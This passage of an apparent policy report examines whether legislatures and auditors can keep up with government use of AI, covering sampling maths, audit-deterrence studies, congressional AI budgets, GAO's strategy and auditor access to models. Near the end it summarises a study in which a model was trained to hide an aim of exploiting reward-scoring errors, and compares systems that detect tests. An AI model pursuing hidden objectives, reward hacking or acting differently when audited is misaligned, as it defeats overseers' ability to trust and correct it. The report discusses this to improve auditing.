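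Data from other companies suggest that this company was not unusual in reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For "fleet operators", the accounts with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

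Programmers who use AI to review code still struggle with the volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem. This finding is based on correlations, and interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI because they have too much to review. Among the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. The tools also added some review work, since 89% checked whether the comments that AI tools had posted were valid.

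Software should be a relatively easy case for reviewers. The author and reviewer work for the same company and both want the product to work. Automated tests catch many errors, and a team can often undo a bad change within minutes. Government overseers examine decisions by people who may not want them to find anything, and the harm from a bad decision, such as a family going six months without benefits, can be hard to undo.

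He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, goes further in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. He thinks agencies' use of language models should be limited by how much text their staff can properly review. That would keep *g* down when an agency can't raise *h* or *b*. But an agency that wants to overwhelm its overseers with text has little reason to limit itself voluntarily, so a legislature or court would probably have to impose the limit.

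### Tasks with a right answer

The figure of 1.1 for careful code review is not a law of nature. For some tasks, computers have made checking almost free.

Mathematics is the clearest example. Someone who writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean can have a computer check that every step follows from the ones before it. Finding the proof may take years, but the computer can check it in minutes or hours, whether a person or a model wrote it. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as written in the formal language, is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't have to follow the argument.

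Some government decisions come close to this. A program can recalculate a pension from the legal formula, look for invoices an agency paid twice, or confirm that a permit came after the required notice. If an agency decides ten times as many pensions, an auditor with the data can recalculate them all with a little more computing time. *h* is then so large that the auditor's budget hardly matters.

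Legal reasoning is harder to check, and how much harder depends on the question. In Ascher's example, if a model concludes that a rule is consistent with a particular court case, a lawyer can read the case to check. If the model concludes that the rule is consistent with every relevant case, the lawyer would have to search for cases it might have missed, which could take as long as doing the research from scratch. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model's answer when checking it would take as much effort as working out the answer themselves.

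Summaries of public comments may belong in that category. To be sure that a summary left out nothing important, staff might have to read all the comments. Ascher suggests two tests that take less work. An agency could have the model summarise comments on an old rule and compare the result with what its staff wrote at the time, or pick out comments it knows are significant and check whether the model's summary includes them. Overseers could use the same tests. Either test would show how reliable the model usually is, but wouldn't prove that any particular summary is complete.

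Checking is hardest when a question has no agreed answer, such as whether a regulator gave enough weight to safety compared with cost. AI can collect the arguments, but two careful reviewers may still disagree, and running the model again won't settle their disagreement.

Even so, challengers have one advantage in court, because they may need to find only one serious failure in a rule, while the agency has to get every important point right. According to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), a US court can find a rule "arbitrary and capricious" for reasons that include the agency ignoring an important aspect of the problem or giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. A challenger can use its own model to search for such failures and give the worst ones to a lawyer.

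The lawyer's time then limits how much can be checked. If the model reports 50 possible errors and 48 are trivial or wrong, somebody still has to read all 50. The agency can also run the same search before it publishes the rule and fix what it finds. That would improve the rules but leave challengers with fewer easy targets.

### How a few hundred cases can be enough

The formula so far assumes overseers want to review a particular share of all actions. For some purposes, however, the number of cases they review matters much more than the share.

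Suppose a fault affects 1% of an agency's decisions. An auditor who reviews one decision at random has a 99% chance of missing the fault. Over 300 random decisions, that chance falls to about 5% (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), so the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. This is true whether the agency makes 100,000 decisions or 100 million, as long as the sample is random and the auditor recognises the fault when it appears.

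| Share of decisions with the fault | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In the invented benefits example, coverage fell from 10% to 4%, but the auditor still reviewed 40,000 claims. If those claims were chosen at random, the reviews would very probably reveal any fault that affects at least one claim in 10,000. By this measure, the auditor has become better at finding common faults, even though it reviews a smaller share of the claims.

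The auditor has to choose the sample, or at least be sure nobody at the agency has influenced it. Reviewers also miss faults. If they recognise a fault only half the time, they need about 600 cases instead of 300 to be equally sure of finding one that affects 1% of decisions. And some faults, such as duplicate payments, don't show up in single cases.

An auditor who sees a fault once also learns little about how common it is. One bad case in 300 might reflect a fault that affects 1% of decisions or a much rarer one that the auditor happened to catch. To estimate the harm, or to convince a court that the problem is widespread, the auditor usually needs a larger sample.

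### One model, one set of faults

AI can make sampling more powerful because one model may replace many people. Suppose 500 caseworkers decide benefit claims and one of them wrongly rejects self-employed applicants. That caseworker handles 0.2% of the claims, and only some of those come from self-employed people, so a sample of a few hundred will probably miss the problem. If one model decides all the claims and has the same fault, it affects every self-employed applicant, so a sample of the same size is more likely to catch it.

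Auditors can also test a model in ways they can't test people. They might write 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant is employed and the other self-employed, then see how often the model's answers differ. As Ascher notes, a language model can answer the same question differently at different times, so the auditors should run each pair several times. The test costs the same whether the model goes on to decide ten thousand claims or ten million, so its cost per decision falls as the model decides more claims.

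Caputo proposes a standard called "deference to audit", under which courts would give more weight to whether an agency had properly audited its AI tools and less to its claims of expertise. A good audit could then support many decisions, and Caputo expects reusable tests like this to hold down the cost of oversight. But a bad audit would also protect many decisions, so courts would need some way to judge an audit's quality.

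A single instruction can also affect many decisions. HUD's reviewers worked through more than 1,000 sections of regulations, and one instruction made elimination the default for all of them. An overseer who found that instruction would know to look for rules that the tool had recommended eliminating without a good reason. Ascher suggests that challengers could argue that officials unlawfully rubber-stamped AI drafts. Lawyers could adapt that argument to rules on any subject. Courts haven't yet decided whether it works, and each challenger would still need evidence that the agency had used AI on the rule in question.

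A test is only valid for the system that the auditor tested. If the agency updates the model, changes the prompt or starts to use the system for a different group of applicants, the old results may no longer apply. Caputo proposes that the law treat some model updates as changes to the rule that the model applies, so that the agency would have to go through a new public process. Otherwise, if an agency updated its model every month and an auditor's tests took two months, the results could always be out of date by the time the tests were finished.

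A fault repeated across many cases does more damage before anyone finds it. A caseworker's mistake may harm a few dozen people in a month, but the same mistake in a model can harm thousands in a day. Auditors need to test the model before it goes into use or soon afterwards, because even a cheap and accurate test a year later would mostly document benefits that people had already lost.

### The person whose case was wrong

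Sampling does very little for most of the people a fault affects. If an agency makes a million decisions and gets 1% wrong, it wrongs 10,000 people. A random sample of 300 decisions will include about three of their cases.

Whether the others can be helped depends on the cause of the mistake. If the auditor traces the fault to the model, the agency can search for all cases with the same features and decide them again. AI could make that search quick, and people who never complained would benefit. But some mistakes have no common cause, so testing the model won't find the people affected and correcting it won't help them. One applicant's payslip may have been scanned badly, and another may share a name with someone who owes the government money.

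Wrongly rejected applicants need someone to look at their own case, through an appeal, an ombudsman or a court. The cost of these reviews rises with the number of decisions. If the error rate stays at 1% and the number of decisions grows tenfold, ten times as many people will have grounds to appeal, and courts may be unable to hear them all. An agency could therefore do well in every audit while the people it wrongly rejected waited longer for a hearing.

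Better accuracy could solve this problem. If the agency's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while its decisions increased tenfold, the number of people with grounds to appeal would stay the same. But the agency would have to show that the rate had fallen, most obviously by having an independent auditor check a random sample of its decisions.

### Do audits change what officials do?

An audit can also affect decisions that the auditor never looks at, if officials behave better because they might be audited. Two studies of local governments measured this effect before modern language models existed, but they concern officials' incentives, which AI doesn't remove.

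In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance that the central government's audit agency would examine its project. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug into them to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent.

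In villages with the usual chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. The guaranteed audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to treat as theft.

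Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied Brazil in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018). Since 2003, the federal government had used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. Because the choice was random, the researchers could compare municipalities that had been audited before with similar ones facing their first audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. This is a relative reduction, so it is smaller than the eight percentage points Olken found, which amounted to nearly a third of the missing money. A past audit also made later legal action against corruption about 20% more likely. The researchers concluded that the reduction came mostly from officials' fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties, and less from their fear of losing elections.

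The Indonesian result is a reason not to rely on small samples for everything. A 4% chance of an audit was enough to find out that villages were misusing money, but guaranteed audits prevented a great deal of misuse that the 4% chance did not. Olken's study compares only 4% with 100%, so it doesn't show how much raising the chance to 20% would have reduced misuse.

With AI, an official's chance of being audited at least once may matter more than the chance that any one decision is audited. For a village official who builds one road, a 4% audit rate means a 4% chance of being audited, but an official responsible for an AI system may answer for thousands of decisions. In the invented example, suppose an official used to be responsible for ten claims and the auditor reviewed 10% of all claims at random. The chance that the auditor would review at least one of the official's claims was about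 65%. If AI makes the same official responsible for 100 claims and the auditor reviews 4%, the chance rises to about 98%.

That should discourage an official from setting up a system that treats everyone unfairly, because almost any sample will include some of its decisions. It does less to discourage a single corrupt favour, because the chance that the auditor will pick that decision has fallen from 10% to 4% and the official can hide it among 99 ordinary ones. Overseers facing a large rise in volume could use random samples to watch the system as a whole and save some reviews for decisions where a favour would be worth most, such as large contracts.

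Officials also have to be answerable for what the model does. If the agency can blame the software, as government lawyers tried to do with ChatGPT in the humanities grants case, even a high chance of an audit won't deter anyone. The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for national governments, which were checking local ones and had paid for the roads and programmes being audited. In Brazil, federal police and prosecutors could act on what the auditors found. An auditor that examines the national executive may have to rely on that executive to prosecute its own officials, so the same number of audits could deter much less.

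## Can overseers afford to use AI?

If AI speeds up the executive more than it cuts the cost of a review, overseers need more money or staff to keep up. American history suggests that a better-equipped legislature can change what a president does, though the evidence has large gaps.

### Congress before and after 1945

An executive order is a president's written instruction to officials on how to carry out the law. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2015) asked whether presidents issue more of these orders to bypass a hostile Congress. They expected the answer to depend on the legislature's capacity, meaning its staff, money and independent sources of information. A Congress with few staff struggles to write detailed laws, and vague laws leave a president room to act alone. With more staff, Congress can give an opposing president less discretion and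 check how the president uses it.

Bolton and Thrower date the main change to the mid-1940s. In 1914 the committees of both chambers had little more than 300 staff in total, and for decades Congress borrowed experts from the agencies it was meant to oversee. A 1946 law provided for up to four professional staff on each committee. The number of committee staff nearly doubled by 1950 and has since passed 3,000.

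The study counted the executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013, except ceremonial ones such as those creating flags. It compared years when the president's party controlled both chambers with years of divided government, when the other party held at least one. The statistical model accounted for differences between individual presidents and for wars, inflation, federal spending and changes of administration.

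Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders a year under divided government than under unified government, but from 1945 onwards they issued 10% fewer. A hostile Congress seems to have pushed presidents to act alone when it was weak and held them back once it was stronger.

But a lot else changed around the same time. The Second World War ended, and a 1946 law made agencies consult the public before many major actions. Only six of the 40 years before 1945 had divided government, so the first result rests on very few cases. Bolton and Thrower got a similar result using the ideological distance between the president and Congress, which varied much more. The second result is shakier, because the fall in orders was no longer statistically significant when they moved the break from 1945 to 1946.

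They also ran a test that didn't depend on choosing a year, and found that the effect of divided government changed as committee staff and legislative spending grew. Their published estimates imply that divided government would lead a president facing 300 committee staff to issue about a third more orders, and one facing 3,000 to issue about a fifth fewer. The effect would change direction at roughly 1,100 staff.

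These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers had no staff numbers for 57 of the 105 years in this test, so they filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the years they did have. Before 1945, they had numbers only for 1914, 1930 and 1935. They found no similar effect from growth in the president's own resources, which rules out one rival explanation. However, a president who issues fewer executive orders may be using memoranda or regulations instead, which the study didn't count.

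American states would make a better test. Some state legislatures have large permanent staffs and others have almost none, and governors' powers also vary, so researchers could compare many cases instead of relying on one change in the 1940s. Bolton and Thrower suggested such a study, which would also be more useful for judging AI because states are adopting the tools at different speeds.

### What has Congress bought?

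The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. About half the licences are now in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a *Washington Post* investigation carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House allows Claude.

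The number of licences in use doesn't show how often people use them or what for. Most examples in the investigation involve publicity, research or letters from constituents. A 22-year-old press secretary saves three or four hours a week, partly by having Claude find local reporters' contact details. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions, which is much closer to oversight. Copilot refuses to criticise politicians or parties, so it may not help House staff with a pointed attack on an administration.

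House offices also buy AI tools for themselves. POPVOX, a civic-technology company, searched House spending records for AI products. Its *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* identifies $156,693 of purchases between January 2025 and March 2026, 72% of it for ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was three and a half times that of a year earlier. Committees, which do most of the formal oversight, accounted for only about $34,000.

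That total leaves out a great deal, including Copilot, which no entry in the records names, and AI features inside larger subscriptions. POPVOX also found no clear AI purchases in the Senate's records, which are harder to search, but senators and their staff plainly use AI tools.

Still, members' offices had only about $103,000 in identifiable AI spending over those 15 months, or roughly one cent of every $100 in their budgets, so an office that wants a chatbot can afford one.

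Getting permission can be harder. Wilson, a former House committee official now at the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, told appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the House often takes more than a year to approve new technology. Some suppliers never get a formal answer. The House puts a small update to an approved tool through the same assessment as a new system that needs constituents' private data. It has already approved the best-known chatbots, so these delays probably matter most for specialised tools, such as software for searching a large set of subpoenaed documents.

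Wilson asked for $2.15 million in total:

- $1 million would pay for a six-person office to train House staff and help them adopt AI.
- $650,000 would let eight support bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, each compare at least two tools.
- $500,000 would pay for more people to assess new technology and a faster route for low-risk products.

The foundation already trains congressional staff, so it has a professional interest in the first idea, but other evidence also points to a need for training. Most staff interviewed for the *Post*'s investigation said they didn't know the rules on AI. In the summer of 2026, one congresswoman's office filed an amendment to a defence bill with a summary copied from Claude, including the time-stamp.

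### The Library of Congress's platform

The largest request came from the Library of Congress, which includes the Congressional Research Service. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library asked for $5.4 million to build a central platform where it could develop and run its own models. Robert Newlen, the acting librarian, warned that both the Library and Congress would fall behind without one.

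Wilson thought the money would probably be wasted. The Library wanted to train models on confidential congressional data but said it could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. She argued that no AI system can meet that standard, so the platform might sit unused while commercial products improved. The research service had been testing AI summaries of bills for years and still had thousands left to summarize.

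Her strongest criticism is of the standard. People make mistakes too, so the Library could compare the model's error rate with its analysts' and decide how much checking each task needs. But her criticism doesn't address the case for keeping confidential material in-house. A committee planning an investigation may not want its questions on a system that someone else controls, even if that system is better.

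On 8 December 2026, three days before temporary government funding was due to expire, appropriators released a spending bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would fund Congress and its support bodies through September 2027 but keep most agencies on temporary funding until 19 March.

*Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026), a newsletter article that argues for a stronger Congress, reports that the bill would give House members $225 million more for their offices, bringing the total to $1.075 billion. Senate committees would get $35 million more, a rise of about 13%, and an account for modernising the House would double to $8 million. The bill does not include the Library's platform, but the instructions that accompany it could still direct some of the modernisation money towards ideas like Wilson's.

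So Congress's negotiators chose to fund people rather than AI. The increase for House members' offices alone is more than 40 times what the Library wanted for its platform.

### Why people cost more than software

That choice may be sensible even for an overseer that plans to use AI heavily. Suppose an audit office has a model read a million contracts at one cent each, or $10,000 in total. The model flags 2% of them, so staff have 20,000 contracts to check. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people's work for a year. At $100 an hour, they cost $500,000, 50 times as much as running the model.

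Halving the model's price would save this office $5,000. A better model that flagged only 0.2% of the contracts, without missing more of the real problems, would save it $450,000. Overseers should therefore be willing to pay for the most accurate tools they can get, because a cheap model that raises many false alarms can be expensive to use.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same tool can be affordable for one overseer and useless to another. A committee with four staff could pay $10,000 to have the contracts read, but it couldn't spare three people to spend a year checking which of the 20,000 warnings were right.

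Setting up a system also costs money, because somebody has to clean the data, test the model on past cases, keep the records secure and train staff to use the system. Much of that cost is the same for a small overseer as for a large one, so a state auditor or a small country's audit office will find it harder to bear. Several small offices could share the work if their laws let them share the tools.

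### How does the executive compare?

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. That figure is hard to compare with anything known about Congress. It counts uses rather than money or people, so a chatbot for a whole department and a small tool for sorting emails could each count as one. The inventory rules also exclude the intelligence agencies and don't require the Defense Department to list individual uses.

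In July 2025 the Defense Department announced AI agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, about 37 times the Library's request. The department may spend far less than those ceilings, which also don't measure what the armed forces spend on AI inside weapons or through other suppliers.

Civilian spending on AI is no easier to measure, because agencies often buy AI as part of larger software and cloud contracts. POPVOX had the same problem with spending by the House, which paid Microsoft about $2.2 million for products and services whose descriptions in the records are too vague to separate out any AI.

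The executive's total AI spending includes money for running hospitals, collecting taxes and fighting wars, which Congress doesn't need to match. A model that helps a doctor read a scan doesn't make the health department harder to oversee, so the ratio of the two sides' totals doesn't measure the executive's advantage. A fairer comparison would be between what an agency spends on using AI to write rules, decide cases and answer information requests, and what its overseers spend on checking that work. Neither side publishes those figures.

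Even so, the executive can tolerate failed experiments. An agency with hundreds of AI projects can drop the worst half and still have learned a good deal, whereas the Library asked for one platform and didn't get it.

### GAO's plan

GAO is better prepared than most of Congress's support bodies. It already has an Innovation Lab, where staff can test tools in a secure space before the rest of the office uses them, so Wilson left GAO out of her proposed fund for such testing.

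GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) describes how the agency chooses which uses of AI to adopt. Staff and managers suggest uses, and an AI Council of technical and scientific leaders reviews them. The council considers the likely return on investment and whether GAO should build or buy the tool, then makes a recommendation to a more senior board, which decides. Any tool meant for wide use must first go through a pilot. GAO also re-established the post of chief technology officer in June and says it will continue its work on AI agents.

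AI-generated material that informs an audit must pass the human review that GAO already required and rest on sources that people can check, and GAO must disclose it. The strategy also says that AI can't replace site visits and other first-hand evidence. These rules will slow GAO down, but they reduce the risk of an invented citation, which an agency could use to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

GAO rates its own progress in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. It rates four areas "developing" and the fifth, data and infrastructure, only "foundational". Much of what GAO has learned is in documents from past audits, not in organised databases, and the office still has to list its internal data and assess their quality. Until it does, it may be hard to use a model to connect a new finding with a similar one from ten years ago.

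GAO's strategy doesn't say how much the agency spends on AI. GAO still has to develop a way to track the costs and benefits of each use and connect them to its budget. It plans to have measures of results in each area before it updates the strategy in 2027. If those measures include the hours each audit takes, they would help show whether AI makes audits cheaper or just adds another step.

GAO's overall budget has been a much bigger worry. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill to cut it by 25%. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch*, a summary by opponents of the bill, said this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs, over a quarter of GAO's staff. Under that cut, GAO would have had to make each review 25% cheaper to complete as many as it does now, even if agencies worked no faster.

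*Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans proposed $860 million for GAO in November, nearly 6% more than the year before. The December bill has $861 million. Pay rises and inflation could absorb much of the increase, so GAO may not be able to do much more than it does today. But it could plan its AI work without also planning to lose a quarter of its staff.

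### Who sets the budget and runs the computers?

An auditor needs money that the people it audits can't take away. GAO's funding is fairly well protected because the president has to include its budget request in the government's budget without changing it, and Congress then decides how much to provide. Inspectors general usually get their money through the budgets of the agencies they audit, which gives the executive more influence over it.

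The House's proposed cut shows that independence from the executive isn't enough to protect an overseer's budget if the legislature's majority supports the president. GAO had repeatedly found that the Trump administration was breaking the law by withholding money Congress had approved. The House bill would also have barred GAO from suing over withheld money under the 1974 budget law unless Congress specifically authorised it. The Senate version dropped that restriction.

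In the UK, a commission of members of parliament, rather than the Treasury, examines the National Audit Office's budget request and puts it to the House of Commons. This limits ministers' influence over the budget, although the governing party normally has a majority in the Commons. Any auditor would be safer with a multi-year budget, because a government embarrassed by one report couldn't punish the auditor in the next year's budget. It would also help with AI projects, which often take more than a year to produce benefits.

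Who controls the computing also matters. GAO's strategy says that when GAO uses commercial models, it will protect its data through its own systems and its contracts with suppliers. An overseer that ran its AI on a computing service managed by the executive would have less protection, because the executive might be able to see which records the overseer was searching, or withdraw the service during a dispute. Congress was in a similar position when it borrowed its experts from the agencies, and the 1940s reforms were partly meant to give it experts of its own.

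Sharing systems can still make sense for routine work. An audit office loses little by using a government-wide payroll system, but it should be much more careful about where it keeps the evidence for an unfinished audit.

### Who can dismiss the overseer?

Even a well-funded overseer may be reluctant to publish a damaging report if the president can dismiss its head. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could then give notice and dismiss them again.

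Congress may find it difficult to protect overseers better from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Court reasoned that people who use the president's power must answer to the president.

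A law that let the president dismiss inspectors general only for misconduct would face a serious legal challenge, because they work inside executive agencies. The same is true of a law giving that protection to the inspector general for AI that Rozenshtein proposes. It isn't obvious that inspectors general use the president's power, since they investigate and report but don't regulate anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

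GAO has stronger legal protection because it belongs to the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may "establish independent agencies to assist it with its functions". The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General, but Congress can, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing a reason listed in the law.

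President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first bill to create GAO because it would have let only Congress remove the Comptroller General. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so Congress can't easily give GAO the power to order agencies to fix the problems it finds. The White House budget office now argues that GAO has no authority over the executive at all.

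The president does nominate the Comptroller General, and the current vacancy shows how much that matters. A commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to recommend candidates, and the law requires at least three names (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). The last search took the commission more than a year. This time members had 24 hours to find candidates (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*).

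Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, reports that Democrats accused Republicans of skipping the commission's bipartisan deliberations before President Trump nominated Eric Ueland of the White House budget office to lead GAO. A spokesman for Republican Senator John Curtis said Curtis was concerned that the nomination was too partisan for such a long and independent appointment.

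The December spending bill would let a congressional committee choose the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Government Publishing Office without the president, but it would not change how the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is chosen. Whoever is chosen will have up to 15 years to decide how GAO uses its AI tools. A Comptroller General who wanted to avoid confrontation could use them to produce more reports on minor inefficiencies, and GAO's productivity figures would still be very high.

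In the UK, as in many other countries, the executive helps choose the chief auditor, but the prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the parliamentary committee that works with the auditor. The chair is normally an opposition member, which makes it harder for a government to appoint a compliant auditor. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and removal takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

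### Do legislatures lack resources or will?

One objection to focusing on budgets is that legislators who don't want to investigate their own president won't do so with better tools. Considerable evidence supports this. Congress called GAO's leaders to testify much less often in 2025 than in 2022, although GAO produced about as many reports as usual. With Republicans in control of the White House and both chambers, a House committee voted to shrink GAO, which had kept finding fault with the administration.

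Bolton and Thrower partly agree. They expect a capable Congress to restrain a president it opposes and to give an ally more freedom. Consistent with this, they find that presidents after 1945 issued the most executive orders when their own party controlled Congress. They conclude that restraining the executive takes a legislature with "not only the will but also the ability to do so". If they are right, AI would do little for oversight while one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, but could do a lot once control was divided.

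But legislators sometimes defend their institution against a president of their own party, particularly when the dispute is over who controls public money or when they no longer need the president's support. The Republicans who ran the Senate rejected the House's cuts to GAO, and they won. Thom Tillis, the Republican who kept Ueland's nomination out of a group vote, is retiring.

A committee that lacks resources can also seem to lack the will to investigate. If its staff are fully occupied with this month's hearings, it may never open an inquiry that its members would have supported. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and drafting laws. She may be the kind of legislator who gains most from it. But the tasks mentioned in the *Post*'s investigation don't include checking on the governor,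 so her case shows that AI can make up for a lack of staff, but not that it leads to more oversight.

The best argument for paying for oversight capacity even when the will to use it is missing is that the will can return faster than the capacity can be built. Control of Congress can change in a day, but it takes years to train auditors, organise data and learn which AI tools can be trusted. If the House had cut GAO by a quarter in 2026, a new majority in 2027 would have inherited a much weaker auditor and couldn't have rebuilt it before the next election. Legislators who expect to lose power also have a selfish reason to keep overseers strong, since they will soon need those overseers themselves.

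Divided government in the American sense is rare in parliamentary systems, so extra AI tools for the majority's members may do little to restrain the ministers they support. The money would probably do more if it went to opposition members and to an auditor who can choose what to investigate without the majority's approval.

Democrats take control of the US Congress in January 2027, and if the December bill becomes law, they will have both more staff and more reason to investigate. Rosa DeLauro, who will chair the House Appropriations Committee, has already talked about strengthening its ability to investigate. A surge in oversight in 2027 would therefore not show whether money or motive caused it. Researchers could learn more by comparing committees under the same leadership that received larger and smaller funding increases, and by recording which of them used AI to search documents and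 which used it mainly to write press releases. They would learn most if Congress still had the extra staff and tools the next time one party controlled the White House and both chambers, but investigated no more than it did in 2025.

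## Who controls the government AI systems that need auditing?

An auditor with enough staff and a secure budget still needs access to the systems it wants to examine. When a government agency uses AI to decide benefit claims, it often runs one company's model on another company's computers, and it may know little more about the model than an outsider does. The auditor then has to seek evidence from the agency and both companies, because each holds part of it.

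### What does an auditor need?

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for buying AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a June draft distinguished four roles. A developer trains the model, and an operator hosts and runs it. An integrator adapts it to a particular job by writing its instructions, choosing which documents it can search and limiting what it can do. A service provider delivers the finished product to officials. One company may fill all four roles, and an agency may fill some of them itself.

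An auditor needs five things to examine such a system:

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed version of the model | Testing the system that affects real people | The vendor, unless the agency runs the model itself |
| Instructions and settings | Seeing what policy the agency gave the model | The agency, or an integrator working for it |
| Training and reference data | Looking for gaps and past bias | The vendor has the training data; the agency has the manuals and past cases the model consults |
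| Logs of inputs and outputs | Checking what happened in real cases | The agency, the vendor or both |
| A place to run tests | Trying out cases without affecting anyone's claim | The vendor, with the agency's permission |

The evidence that the agency holds is often the most revealing. In the humanities grants case, the court learned far more from the one-line question that DOGE put to ChatGPT than it would have from the model's weights.

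Logs are most useful if they record the input, the output, the time, the official who acted on the result and the version of the system in use. The agency also needs version control, meaning a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its settings. Without that record, an auditor reviewing a claim rejected in June can't tell which model, instructions and settings were in use at the time.

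Owning the logs doesn't guarantee that the agency will have them when an auditor asks. An earlier draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of its prompts, the model's outputs and the logs. It also required vendors to delete all of this when the contract ended, unless the government said otherwise, so an agency that forgot to export its logs would lose them. The June draft required vendors' audit logs to track processing without capturing the government data itself, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). That protects claimants' privacy, but such a log might show only that the system processed a file at 10:42, not what it recommended, so the agency would have to keep the contents itself.

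### What can each kind of access show?

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. This is enough to measure error rates on cases with known answers, or to find out whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants differently. It isn't enough to explain why the model does so, and the auditor learns little about untested inputs. For example, if a fraud model flags people only when they have both moved house twice in a year and opened a foreign bank account, an auditor who tested each factor separately would find nothing wrong.

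White-box access also lets auditors inspect the model's weights, code or internal workings. Many government algorithms are scoring formulas, and an auditor who can read the formula can see how it scores someone with two moves and a foreign account. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a language model this way. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that white-box access still helps, because auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, study the model's internal activity, and retrain a copy to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. But the weights don't show how officials use the model's answers.

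Documentary access means reading documents about the system, such as its design papers, the vendor's test results and the agency's approvals. Auditors can use these to establish what the agency wanted the system to do, which faults it knew about and who agreed to use it anyway, but not to confirm that the system works as described.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that an audit's success can depend on the auditors' access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the aim then tried to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

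Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which helped more. Most government auditors are looking for something simpler than a hidden aim. Black-box tests combined with good logs and documents will often be enough to find out whether a benefits model is accurate and fair. White-box access matters more if the auditor suspects rare or deliberately concealed behaviour.

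### Is the tested system the one in use?

None of these tests helps much if the auditor tests a system that differs from the one the government runs. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

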